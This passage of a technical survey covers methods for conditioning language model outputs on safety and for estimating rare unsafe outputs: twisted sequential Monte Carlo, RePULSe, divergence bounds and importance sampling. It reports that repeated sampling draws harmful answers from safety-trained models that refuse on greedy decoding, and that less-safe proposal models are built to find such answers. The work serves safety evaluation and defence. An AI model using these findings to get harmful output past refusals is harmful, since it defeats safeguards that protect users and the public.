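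Venkatraman and colleagues train a diffusion model to produce the conditioned noise, using reinforcement learning instead of examples. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) extends the method to generators whose internal representation is a sequence of tokens, and notes that the method doesn't need gradients through f. A checker with only two answers is therefore less of an obstacle, although training still has to find safe noises by trial and error. The conditioned noise can also be high-dimensional and split into distant clusters, and sampling it remains intractable in general.

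### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

For language models, the quantity to learn is the completion probability h(s), the chance that the base model finishes a partial text s safely. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns an estimate of h(s) and uses it to decide which partial texts to continue. Statisticians had already used twisted sequential Monte Carlo for other models, and earlier versions for language models looked only a few tokens ahead. The 2024 method learns estimates for conditions that apply only to the finished text.

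The learned estimate ψ(s) is called a twist function. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps K partial texts in parallel and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each text s by one token v, drawn from the base model or from another sampler q.
2. Give the extended text the weight [p(v|s)/q(v|s)]·[ψ(sv)/ψ(s)], which is large if the new token made a safe ending more likely.
3. Draw K texts from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This copies promising texts and drops unpromising ones.

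At the last token, the checker's actual verdict replaces ψ(sv), and the method returns one text chosen in proportion to the final weights.

In the earlier example, the model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and 1% of the completions of A and 90% of those of B are safe. With K = 100, about 90 texts start with A and 10 with B. If the estimates are exact, each text that starts with A has a weight proportional to 0.01, and each that starts with B has a weight proportional to 0.9. After resampling, about nine texts start with A and 91 with B, which matches the proportions in the conditioned distribution.

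Even with exact estimates, a finite K causes some error. Suppose the base model now finishes all 100 texts without further resampling. Unsafe texts get a final weight of 0, safe texts that start with A get 1/0.01 = 100, and safe texts that start with B get 1/0.9. About nine times in ten, none of the A texts ends safely, so the method returns a B text. Overall, it returns an A text about 5% of the time instead of 9%. The error vanishes as K grows.

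If the checker is exact, errors in ψ affect fidelity and the amount of computation but don't let unsafe texts through. An unsafe text gets a final weight of zero, so the method fails only if all K texts are unsafe, in which case the provider can refuse.

A learned twist can also improve the choice of tokens. We can draw the next token with probability proportional to p(v|s)·ψ(sv) instead of drawing it from the base model. This is the exact reweighting rule with the estimate ψ in place of h.

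To learn the twist ψ, Zhao and colleagues minimize the mass-covering KL divergence at every text length, because if ψ were too low on the beginnings of some kinds of good text, the sampler would discard them too early. Each update raises ψ on the beginnings of texts from the target and lowers it on beginnings that are likely under the current twist. When rejection sampling is feasible but slow, it can supply the target texts for training, and the learned sampler then generates text faster than rejection sampling does. Otherwise, the method uses its own weighted samples instead.

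If the condition is a required ending, exact training examples are easy to generate. We let the base model write a long text and treat its last ten tokens as the observation. The rest of the text is then an exact sample from the model conditioned on that ending. However, this only provides examples for endings that the model happens to write.

### How close the learned samplers come

The tests used small models. One test conditioned a 33-million-parameter model for children's stories on producing stories that a classifier judged toxic. Conditioning on safety uses the same mathematics with the classifier's verdict reversed, but it is an easier sampling problem because safe stories are common. With a strict toxicity threshold, rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to get one story that met it. The learned sampler came close to the target distribution with orders of magnitude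 fewer draws.

Zhao and colleagues also measured KL divergences on a milder version of this task, on one-star product reviews, and on infilling, where the model writes 15 tokens that lead to a given 10-token ending. They compared the twisted sampler with two methods that train a separate language model as the sampler. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) uses the mass-covering divergence, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the mode-seeking one. Each cell gives the mode-seeking divergence, then the mass-covering one.

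| Sampler | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest mode-seeking divergence and learned twists had the lowest mass-covering divergence, as their training objectives would suggest. On infilling, every sampler was far from the target, although the text was only 15 tokens long. DPG and the learned twists trained on exact examples, while PPO trained only on its own outputs. A required ending is much rarer than a bad review. These figures come from one pass of each sampler, and resampling among many texts would reduce the error.

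Computing such divergences requires the unknown constant that the flow loss leaves out. For a hard rule, this constant is the logarithm of p(S), and sequential Monte Carlo can bound it from both sides. The average weights estimate p(S), and the logarithm of this estimate is too low on average. If we include one exact sample from the target among the K texts and never drop it, the logarithm is too high on average. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the method's output and the target, so a small gap guarantees that the sampler is accurate. This check needs an exact sample, which may be unavailable when safe outputs are rare.

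### Training undesirable outputs down

A sampler that finds unsafe texts can also help retrain the model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses one this way in a method called RePULSe. The method changes the model's weights, so a provider who must keep the model frozen can't use it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it during training. This happens less often as the model improves, so progress stalls. RePULSe trains a second language model to sample from the distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(−β·r(x)), where p is the current model's distribution, r is the reward and β > 0, so it tends to produce low-reward texts that the current model could plausibly write. Each training step combines the usual reinforcement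 learning update with one that lowers the probability of these texts, and the second model keeps adapting as the first one changes.

In a toy test, the small model DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with just two tokens, few enough to add up the exact probability of all completions containing a listed swear word. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then leveled off. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. But without a penalty for moving away from the original model, typical completions became "member member" and "contributor contributor", so a low probability of swearing didn't mean the text was useful.

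Zhao and colleagues then trained two chat models, with 135 million and one billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per step, so it made half as many updates as the alternatives. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs, although for the smaller model the advantage appeared only when bad outputs were rare. It also seemed to make an automated attack less successful, but that test covered only ten prompts.

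RePULSe's advantage depended on a strong KL penalty, which let training nearly finish within the available computation. With weaker penalties, it performed much worse than standard training with twice as many updates. Because of the KL penalty, even ideal training would leave bad outputs with some probability, as in any soft conditioning. A model that already misbehaves rarely may also give the second model too few bad texts to learn from, which could make the method less effective for large, well-trained models. The second model is also a hazard because its purpose is to produce harmful text.

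## How much unsafe probability a close approximation can contain

A learned sampler can be very close to its target and still produce unsafe outputs thousands of times as often as the target does. The largest possible gap depends on how we measure closeness. In this section, π is the target distribution, q is the learned sampler, and q(U) is the probability that it produces an unsafe output.

The same example runs through the whole section. The base model p produces an unsafe output with probability 0.001, and π is the softened target with a penalty of B = 10 on every unsafe output. The formula for soft conditioning gives

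π(U) = 0.001·e^(−10) / (0.999 + 0.001·e^(−10)) ≈ 4.5·10⁻⁸.

In a billion requests, the target would produce about 45 unsafe outputs and the base model about a million. This difference matters in practice because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk for a model that answers billions of queries.

### An untrained sampler that looks nearly perfect

Suppose training starts from the base model and changes nothing, so q = p. On safe outputs, the ratio p/π is 0.999. On unsafe outputs it is about 22,000. The KL divergence is therefore

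KL(p‖π) = 0.999·log(0.999) + 0.001·log(22,000) ≈ −0.001 + 0.010 = 0.009.

The divergence is in nats because the logarithm is natural. The lowest mode-seeking divergence in the previous section's language-model tests was 0.55 nats, about 60 times the untrained sampler's. By this measure, the untrained sampler fits its target very well, even though it hasn't removed any unsafe outputs.

KL divergence is an average over the sampler's outputs, so an error that affects one output in a thousand adds little to it, even if the sampler makes those outputs 22,000 times too likely. A provider who sees a divergence of 0.009 can't tell whether the sampler is almost as safe as the target or no safer than the base model.

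### What each measure of closeness guarantees

Total variation distance covers every event, including U, so

q(U) ≤ π(U) + (total variation distance).

All of an approximation's distance from the target can be unsafe probability, however small π(U) is. In the example, the base model is at distance 0.001 from the target, all of it unsafe probability. To guarantee at most one unsafe output in a million, we need a distance below 10⁻⁶.

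For KL(q‖π), we can separate the question of whether an output is safe from the question of which output it is:

KL(q‖π) = kl(q(U), π(U)) + q(U)·KL(q_U‖π_U) + q(S)·KL(q_S‖π_S).

Here q_U and q_S are q restricted to the unsafe and safe sets and rescaled, and

kl(a, b) = a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

is the divergence between two distributions with only two outcomes. The last two terms in the sum are never negative, so kl(q(U), π(U)) ≤ KL(q‖π). No stronger limit on q(U) follows from the divergence alone, because a sampler that matches π within each set makes both terms zero. The unchanged base model is such a sampler. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same two-outcome formula to compute how far a model must move from the base model to reach a given share of valid outputs.

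The divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖q), also limits q(U), because it is at least kl(π(U), q(U)). Since π(U) is almost zero, kl(π(U), q(U)) is close to −log(1 − q(U)), so q(U) is at most about 1 − e^(−KL(π‖q)).

Many papers instead use Pinsker's inequality to convert a KL divergence into a bound on total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2). *TMPO* (2026), a training method for diffusion models, uses it to limit how much probability any one of several generation paths can lose. This conversion is very loose for rare events. The table gives the largest unsafe mass that each bound allows when π(U) = 4.5·10⁻⁸.

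| Divergence in nats | Limit from KL(q‖π) | Limit from KL(π‖q) | Limit from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000012 | 0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |
| 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.095 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Making the target π safer barely tightens the limit that KL(q‖π) places on q's unsafe mass. If π(U) were a thousand times smaller, a divergence of 0.009 would still allow q an unsafe mass of 0.0006, because π(U) enters the formula only through a logarithm.

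A bound on the largest ratio between q and π is much stronger. If q(x) ≤ M·π(x) for every output x, then adding up over the unsafe outputs gives

q(U) ≤ M·π(U).

With M = 2, the unsafe probability is at most 9·10⁻⁸, so an event that is rare under the target stays rare. The unchanged base model does not meet the M = 2 bound, because its ratio on unsafe outputs is 22,000.

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses a ratio bound to compare a model with one that never saw a particular copyrighted work. Its version for KL divergence also assumes that the log-ratio stays within a stated fraction of its average except with probability δ, and adds δ to the limit. In our example, the log-ratio is about −0.001 on safe outputs and 10 on unsafe ones, so the unsafe outputs are the exceptions and δ is 0.001, the base model's entire unsafe mass.

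Ratio bounds are harder to establish because they have to hold for every output, and they weaken as a text gets longer. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method that can keep the probability of each next token within a factor of e^k of a safe reference model's. These factors multiply, so with k = 0.01, a text of 1,000 tokens can be e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as under the reference model. That is as large as the ratio between the base model and the target in our example. *Anchored Decoding* mostly uses KL budgets instead, on the grounds that a worst-case criterion is too strict for copyright, which depends on substantial similarity between works.

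A ratio bound also limits unsafe probability only relative to the target, so it allows more on prompts where the target has more. If a prompt raises p(U) to 0.9, the target's unsafe mass at B = 10 is about 0.0004, and M = 2 allows about 0.0008. Vyas and colleagues discuss the extreme case of a prompt that contains the protected text and asks the model to print it. The reference model would also print the text, so the bound allows it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy Vyas and colleagues' condition and still enable verbatim copying.

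There are useful measures between KL divergence and the largest ratio. Let C be the average of q(x)/π(x) over the sampler's outputs. The inequality that Wachi and colleagues used for best-of-N selection then gives

q(U) ≤ π(U) + √( (C − 1)·π(U)·(1 − π(U)) ).

For the unchanged base model, C is about 23, so this measure detects the problem. But even C = 1.01 allows an unsafe mass of 2·10⁻⁵, 470 times the target's. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) calls a similar square-root bound "rather useless" for rare events, because the relative error it allows grows without limit as the event gets rarer.

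Higher powers of the ratio do better. For any α > 1,

q(U) ≤ ( average under π of (q/π)^α )^(1/α) · π(U)^(1 − 1/α).

If the average is close to 1, α = 10 limits the unsafe mass to about 2.5·10⁻⁷. As α grows, this bound approaches the one given by the largest ratio. These averages define the Rényi divergences, which *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) proposed using for rare-event probabilities. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) found that KL-based bounds are better for common events and Rényi-based bounds are tighter for sufficiently rare ones. It suggests computing both and using the smaller, which takes little extra work.

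### What a low training loss guarantees

A provider usually doesn't know KL(q‖π), but training minimizes a related quantity,

L = KL(q‖p) + B·q(U).

This has the same form as the loss for Whang and colleagues' pre-generator, with a fixed penalty on unsafe outputs in place of the penalty for mismatched pixels. Neither term can be negative, so

q(U) ≤ L/B.

For the unchanged base model, L is 0.01 and the limit is 0.001, which equals the model's true unsafe probability. However, the loss can't fall to zero. Its minimum, which only q = π attains, is −log(0.999 + 0.001·e^(−10)), or about 0.001. The limit is then about 0.0001, over 2,000 times the sampler's true unsafe probability. With B = 10, the limit therefore can't fall below about one unsafe output in 10,000, even for a perfect sampler.

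A larger penalty improves the guarantee and makes an untrained sampler easier to recognize:

| Penalty B | Loss of the unchanged base model | Lowest possible loss | Limit on q(U) at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The target itself doesn't need such large penalties. Dymetman rearranges the soft-conditioning formula to give the penalty B needed for a chosen rate of unsafe outputs. This penalty is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of an unsafe output have to fall. Reducing the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes B ≈ 6.9. For a prompt with p(U) = 0.9, reaching one in a million takes B ≈ 16. Dymetman recommends choosing the rate first and calculating the penalty from it.

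The bound q(U) ≤ L/B also assumes that we know L, which is an average over the sampler's outputs and has to be estimated from samples. If 1,000 samples from the unchanged base model include no unsafe output, which happens 37% of the time, the estimated loss is exactly zero, lower than any sampler's true loss. The estimate then leaves out the rare outputs that the bound is supposed to limit.

### Training seldom encounters the penalty

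The same rarity makes it hard to train a safe sampler. At an unsafe rate of 0.001, a batch of 32 samples contains at least one unsafe output with probability

1 − 0.999^32 ≈ 3.2%.

In the other 97% of training steps, the penalty is zero, and only the term that keeps q close to the base model contributes. When a batch contains an unsafe output, its average penalty is at least 10/32, or about 0.31, which is 31 times the true average of 0.01.

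As the unsafe rate falls, the signal becomes rarer because fewer batches contain an unsafe output. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, about one batch in 3,100 contains one, and at the target's own rate, about one in 690,000 does. Raising B doesn't help, because it increases the average penalty and its random variation by the same factor. At an unsafe rate of 0.001, the standard deviation of the batch average is 5.6 times its mean, regardless of the penalty's size.

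Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training can still reduce the probability of unsafe outputs it never samples, if the model generalizes from similar ones. RePULSe uses a second model to search for bad outputs, and they also tried giving this model a target that contained only outputs with rewards below a threshold. In limited tests, this target did worse than the one that favors outputs more as their reward falls, perhaps because a threshold gives no signal when no sample falls below it.

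Engineers who estimate rare failure probabilities have the same difficulty and call it a cold start. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by approaching the rare set in stages. At each stage, the method fits a new sampler to the samples that came closest to the rare set, then uses that sampler to draw the next samples. This requires a score for how close each sample came, which a checker that only labels outputs safe or unsafe can't provide. A graded safety penalty would also lower the probability of some safe outputs near the boundary, which reduces fidelity.

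### The two directions of KL divergence

With a hard rule, the target is the conditioned distribution p_S. Ordinary language models, like pre-generators, always assign some probability to unsafe outputs, so KL(q‖p_S) is infinite for them. Dymetman proves that as the penalty grows, the softened target π approaches p_S in total variation distance and in KL(p_S‖π), but KL(π‖p_S) is infinite at every finite penalty.

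The opposite direction, KL(p_S‖q), remains usable. It splits into two parts:

KL(p_S‖q) = −log q(S) + KL(p_S‖q_S).

The first part is the penalty for unsafe mass, and the second measures whether q gives safe outputs the right relative probabilities. An unsafe mass of 1% adds only about 0.01 nats, so training in this direction may produce a q that has a lot of unsafe mass but covers more of the safe outputs.

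Dymetman demonstrates both kinds of failure in a toy language model that generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is valid if its last token equals its first, which is true of about 35% of the base model's outputs. The sampler chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no direct access to the first token when it chooses the last.

Minimizing KL(p_S‖q) gave a sampler with only 39% valid outputs. Minimizing KL(q‖π) with a penalty of 5 put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, while the conditioned distribution gives about 49% to the six valid sequences that don't. With a penalty of 100, one sequence received 99.6% of the probability. Almost all of that sampler's outputs were valid, but its total variation distance from the conditioned distribution was about 0.67, while another sampler of the same limited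 kind could reach about 0.37.

Training causes some of this loss of variety. When Dymetman used a more flexible sampler that could represent the conditioned distribution exactly, training with a large penalty still collapsed.

KL(q‖π) can even be lower for a sampler that is much less faithful. In another of Dymetman's examples, one sampler gives 7% of its probability to invalid outputs but has the valid ones in exactly the right proportions. Another gives only 2% to invalid outputs but puts 88% on a single valid output that should have 36%. The second sampler's divergence from the base model is about 0.78 nats higher, and its invalid mass is 0.05 lower, so it is closer to the target once the penalty exceeds 0.78/0.05, or about 16.

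Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, train with divergences between these two extremes. A parameter α runs from 0, which gives KL(p_S‖q), to 1, which gives KL(q‖p_S). Their formulas imply that when the unsafe mass is small, each unit of it adds about 1/(1 − α) to the divergence. The unchanged base model in our example would therefore have a divergence of about 0.0013 for α = 0.25 and about 1 for α = 0.999.

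The method was tested on a seven-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved the most problems with α = 0.25. With α of 0.995 or more, it matched standard reinforcement learning on the first attempt. A model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, did much better than the original model on the first attempt, but the original did better when both had 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

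Other experiments found the same trade-off. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023), minimizing KL(q‖π) satisfied the target's requirements well but gave little variety, while minimizing KL(π‖q) gave more variety but satisfied the requirements less well. Larger models followed the requirements better but did not close the gap. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that one direction led to a single style of solution and the other to several.

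Kruszewski and colleagues note that allowing some invalid outputs does little harm in theorem proving but could be more concerning when the constraint governs a model's behavior. They point to methods that also run the verifier at inference time.

### A check on each output closes the leak

A provider with an exact checker can discard the unsafe outputs of any learned sampler. The remaining outputs follow q_S, so their unsafe probability is zero however badly the sampler was trained. Applying this filter to the unchanged base model is ordinary rejection sampling.

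Checking also makes the sampler more faithful as measured by KL divergence. By the formula for KL(p_S‖q), the divergence after checking is KL(p_S‖q_S), which is never larger. In Dymetman's toy model, the sampler with 39% valid outputs had a divergence of about 1.02 nats, of which about 0.94 came from its invalid outputs. Discarding them leaves about 0.08. This sampler still isn't much use in practice, because checking the base model's outputs gives the exact distribution and takes only slightly more draws (2.9 rather than 2.6).

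A learned sampler is much more useful when safe outputs are rare. The same formula implies that q(S) is at least e^(−KL(p_S‖q)), so the average number of draws is at most e^(KL(p_S‖q)). If the base model produces a safe output once in a million draws, a sampler with a divergence of 5 nats needs at most about 148 draws on average. An approximation far too crude to use alone can therefore save almost all of the computation.

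This favors training in the mass-covering direction when a checker is available, because the checker can remove unsafe outputs but can't add kinds of safe output that the sampler never produces.

Alternatively, a provider can build the rule into the sampler, as token masking does for grammars. KL(q‖p_S) is then finite if the base model can produce everything the sampler can.

Both approaches depend on an accurate description of the unsafe set. Suppose the penalty comes from a checker that misses 5% of unsafe outputs. Those outputs receive no penalty, so even the ideal target has an unsafe mass of about 5·10⁻⁵, over a thousand times the 4.5·10⁻⁸ that we calculated for an exact checker. Running the same checker again on the finished outputs doesn't remove the unsafe ones it missed.

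### When the fitted sampler is too narrow

The outputs that pass the safety check may still have the wrong relative probabilities. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each output a weight proportional to p(x)/q(x). The correction works poorly if q rarely produces outputs that are common under the target, because the few that appear get very large weights.

*Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Jerfel, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that minimizing KL(q‖π) tends to produce such samplers. Besides favoring a single cluster, it makes the tails of q too light, so outputs far from its center get too little probability. The paper cites a theorem that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with KL(π‖q). In the infilling test from the previous section, this divergence was 4.90 for DPG and 14.07 for PPO, which suggests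 that, apart from constant factors, DPG needs about 130 samples and PPO over a million.

Jerfel and colleagues therefore use KL(q‖π) only to find a starting point, then add more bell curves by minimizing KL(π‖q), which gives more weight to the tails. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, describe this weighting as a drawback when a model is only approximate, because matching the tails can worsen the fit in the center.

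Even so, minimizing KL(π‖q) can leave the sampler too narrow. Lorek and colleagues show this for a standard normal variable conditioned on exceeding 4, which happens about three times in 100,000. The best-fitting normal distribution matches the conditioned distribution's mean of 4.23 and variance of 0.047, but about 15% of it lies below 4. Far above 4, its density falls much faster than the target's, so the importance weights have infinite variance. A checker would remove the outputs below 4 but couldn't fix the tail.

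Wang, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*, show that when the sampler and target are bell curves with the same center, the weights have finite variance only if the sampler's variance is more than half the target's. Lorek and colleagues prove a related result for mixtures of bell curves. If the base distribution is a bell curve, the weights have finite variance if every component of the mixture has more than half the base distribution's variance in every direction.

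They tested this condition on seven problems with event probabilities from about five in a million to four in a thousand. Without the condition, their staged method gave an estimate that was zero or not finite in all 20 runs on four of the problems and in 19 runs on a fifth. With the condition, this never happened. Drawing 100,000 samples from the base distribution produced no instance of the rarest event in 16 of 20 runs.

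Because the target in this study was the rare set, the results apply most directly when safe outputs are rare, or when a provider trains a sampler to look for rare unsafe ones. Lorek and colleagues also caution that finite variance doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate from a limited number of samples. One of their comparison methods satisfied the condition, but its estimates still varied substantially between runs on two of the high-dimensional problems.

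## Estimating the unsafe outputs that remain

A provider has to measure q(U), the probability that its deployed sampler q produces an unsafe output. A small KL divergence doesn't show that this probability is low, and the checker already in use can miss some unsafe outputs, so the provider needs a more accurate judge for the measurement.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If one output in a million were unsafe, ChatGPT would produce about 2,500 unsafe outputs a day.

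### What a clean test shows

The simplest test is to draw n outputs and count the unsafe ones. If the true unsafe rate is u, all n are safe with probability (1 − u)^n, or about e^(−nu). This falls to 5% when nu reaches log 20, which is about 3. So if all n are safe, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is about 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial shows no case of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a drug is harmless. The rule gives only an upper bound, so it can make a side effect look more common than it is, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out.

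After 10,000 clean draws, the bound is 0.0003, which still allows 300,000 unsafe outputs in a billion. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean draws. In the previous section's example, the unchanged base model has an unsafe rate of 0.001, so 3,000 draws from it would include at least one unsafe output 95% of the time. But showing that a sampler is as safe as the softened target, which has an unsafe rate of 4.5·10⁻⁸, would take about 67 million clean draws.

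Estimating the unsafe rate u takes more draws than bounding it. With n draws, the typical relative error is about 1/√(nu), so an error of 10% requires about 100 unsafe outputs. At a rate of one in a million, that means about 100 million draws, and the judge has to examine each one.

### Importance sampling

The previous section used importance sampling to correct a sampler's relative probabilities. It can also estimate q(U), using draws from a distribution g, the proposal, under which unsafe outputs are common. It rests on the identity

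q(U) = average under g of [ q(x)/g(x) ]·1[x∈U].

Each unsafe draw counts as q(x)/g(x) instead of 1, and each safe draw counts as 0. The method needs each output's probability under both distributions, which language models and normalizing flows provide.

Suppose q(U) is 10⁻⁶, and the proposal makes every unsafe output 500,000 times as likely, so half of its outputs are unsafe. Each unsafe draw has a weight of 1/500,000, or 2·10⁻⁶. Out of 1,000 draws, about 500 are unsafe, and the estimate is 500·(2·10⁻⁶)/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. Its typical error is about 3%. Plain sampling would need a billion draws to be as accurate.

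Now suppose the sampler also produces, with probability 9·10⁻⁶, a second kind of unsafe output that the proposal never produces. The true rate is 10⁻⁵, but the estimate is still 10⁻⁶. Repeating the procedure doesn't reveal the problem, because every run gives nearly the same wrong answer.

The identity requires the proposal to give every unsafe output some probability, but a tiny probability hardly helps. If the proposal produces the second kind of unsafe output a thousand times less often than the sampler does, each such output has a weight of 1,000. About nine runs in a million include one, and their estimates jump to about 1. Almost every run therefore gives an estimate that is a tenth of the true value, even though the average over all possible runs is exactly right.

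A common precaution is to draw half of the outputs from the original sampler. No weight can then exceed 2, so these large jumps disappear. But the procedure finds the second kind only half as often as plain sampling would, and can still easily miss it.

The ideal proposal is the sampler conditioned on producing an unsafe output. Every weight would then equal q(U), and the estimate would have no random error. Sampling from this distribution is another case of the conditioning problem, so practical methods have to approximate it.

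### Rare outputs on random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) formulates this problem for language models and calls it low probability estimation. The input is random, and the model always picks its most probable next token. The task is to estimate how often the model picks a particular token.

They tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish word fragments. To find how often each model outputs each token, they ran it on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. For each model and kind of input, they then chose up to 256 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would probably not find even one example of a given chosen token.

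Two of the methods used importance sampling, favoring inputs that raised the target token's score. Another method recorded the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs instead of searching for examples. It split each set of activations into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

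Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. For a true rate t and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton measured the error by t/e − log(t/e) − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. On the four-layer model, the average error was 1.48 for the better importance sampling method, 2.16 for recombined activations and 2.62 for the best constant guess. For a single token, an error of 1.48 means that the estimate is either 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The best method was therefore imprecise, though much better than a constant guess.

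Importance sampling can't work if examples are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton describe a model that prints the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but we can estimate the code's probability as about 2^(−256) by treating the hash as random. So an event's probability can be easy to estimate even when conditioning on the event is hard. This possibility is their main reason for studying methods that don't search for examples.

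### Scoring an estimate of zero

When importance sampling finds no example, its estimate is zero, and Wu and Hilton's error measure becomes infinite. They avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. A provider couldn't make this adjustment because it doesn't know the true rates.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure that stays finite:

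loss = ∫ from t to e of (s − t)·(s + ε)^(−α) ds.

The small number ε > 0 keeps the loss finite at e = 0, and α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's best estimate minimizes its expected value. To compare tokens of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu weight the losses so that the same relative error counts about equally at every rate.

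With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is Wu and Hilton's measure, which penalizes a tenfold underestimate 4.8 times as much as a tenfold overestimate. With α = 1.5 and ε = 0, the two penalties are equal.

The choice of α changed which method performed best on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Parulekar and Liu added a method that searches the space of internal activations in stages, moving closer to the rare event each time. At α = 1.5, it had the lowest loss on two of the three models and tied with recombined activations on the third. At α = 2, recombined activations did better because they tend to overestimate. A provider that fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm might therefore prefer recombined activations, even though they are less accurate.

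Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds. Some activations their search finds may not correspond to any real text. The reference rates are also uncertain, because an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

### Rare harmful answers to a single request

A chatbot usually samples its answers at random, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the other four models, that share ranged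 from 17.9% to 99.5%.

They estimate the rate of unsafe outputs for each request by importance sampling, using a less safe version of the model as the proposal distribution. They keep this version close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the original partway through an answer. They choose the settings by minimizing the mass-covering KL divergence from the ideal proposal, which penalizes a proposal for missing kinds of harmful answer.

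The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴. With plain sampling, 500 draws at that rate would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

The savings may not carry over to other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. With 14,336 samples per run, the method's estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7·10⁻⁵ between runs. Plain sampling with the same number of draws would have given about 2.9·10⁻⁵, so the reweighting made the estimates less precise in this test.

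We can also extrapolate from a less safe version of the model. We blend the two models' token scores, giving weight w to the original and 1 − w to the less safe version. We measure the harmful rate at small w, where harm is common, and extend the trend to w = 1. For a single choice between a safe and an unsafe token, the logarithm of the odds is exactly linear in w. If the odds of the unsafe token are 1 in the less safe version and 10⁻⁶ in the original, they are about 0.03 at w = 0.25 and 0.001 at w = 0.5. A few thousand draws at each point would be enough to fit the line. For whole answers, the linear trend is only an observed pattern.

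In a 2026 test with Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, researchers selected harmful requests that the model had refused in all 100 attempts. They then tried to predict which of these requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation used up to 30 times fewer outputs than plain sampling to predict this equally well, and it predicted better than importance sampling. The test measured how well the estimates separated these requests from the rest, not how accurate the estimated rates were.

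Extrapolation can also miss a kind of harm. Suppose the original model has a second unsafe token with probability 10⁻⁵, and the less safe version gives it about the same probability. At the points we measure, the first unsafe token is so common that the second barely affects the rate. The extrapolated estimate is therefore still 10⁻⁶, although the true total is 1.1·10⁻⁵.

### Sampling only from the original model

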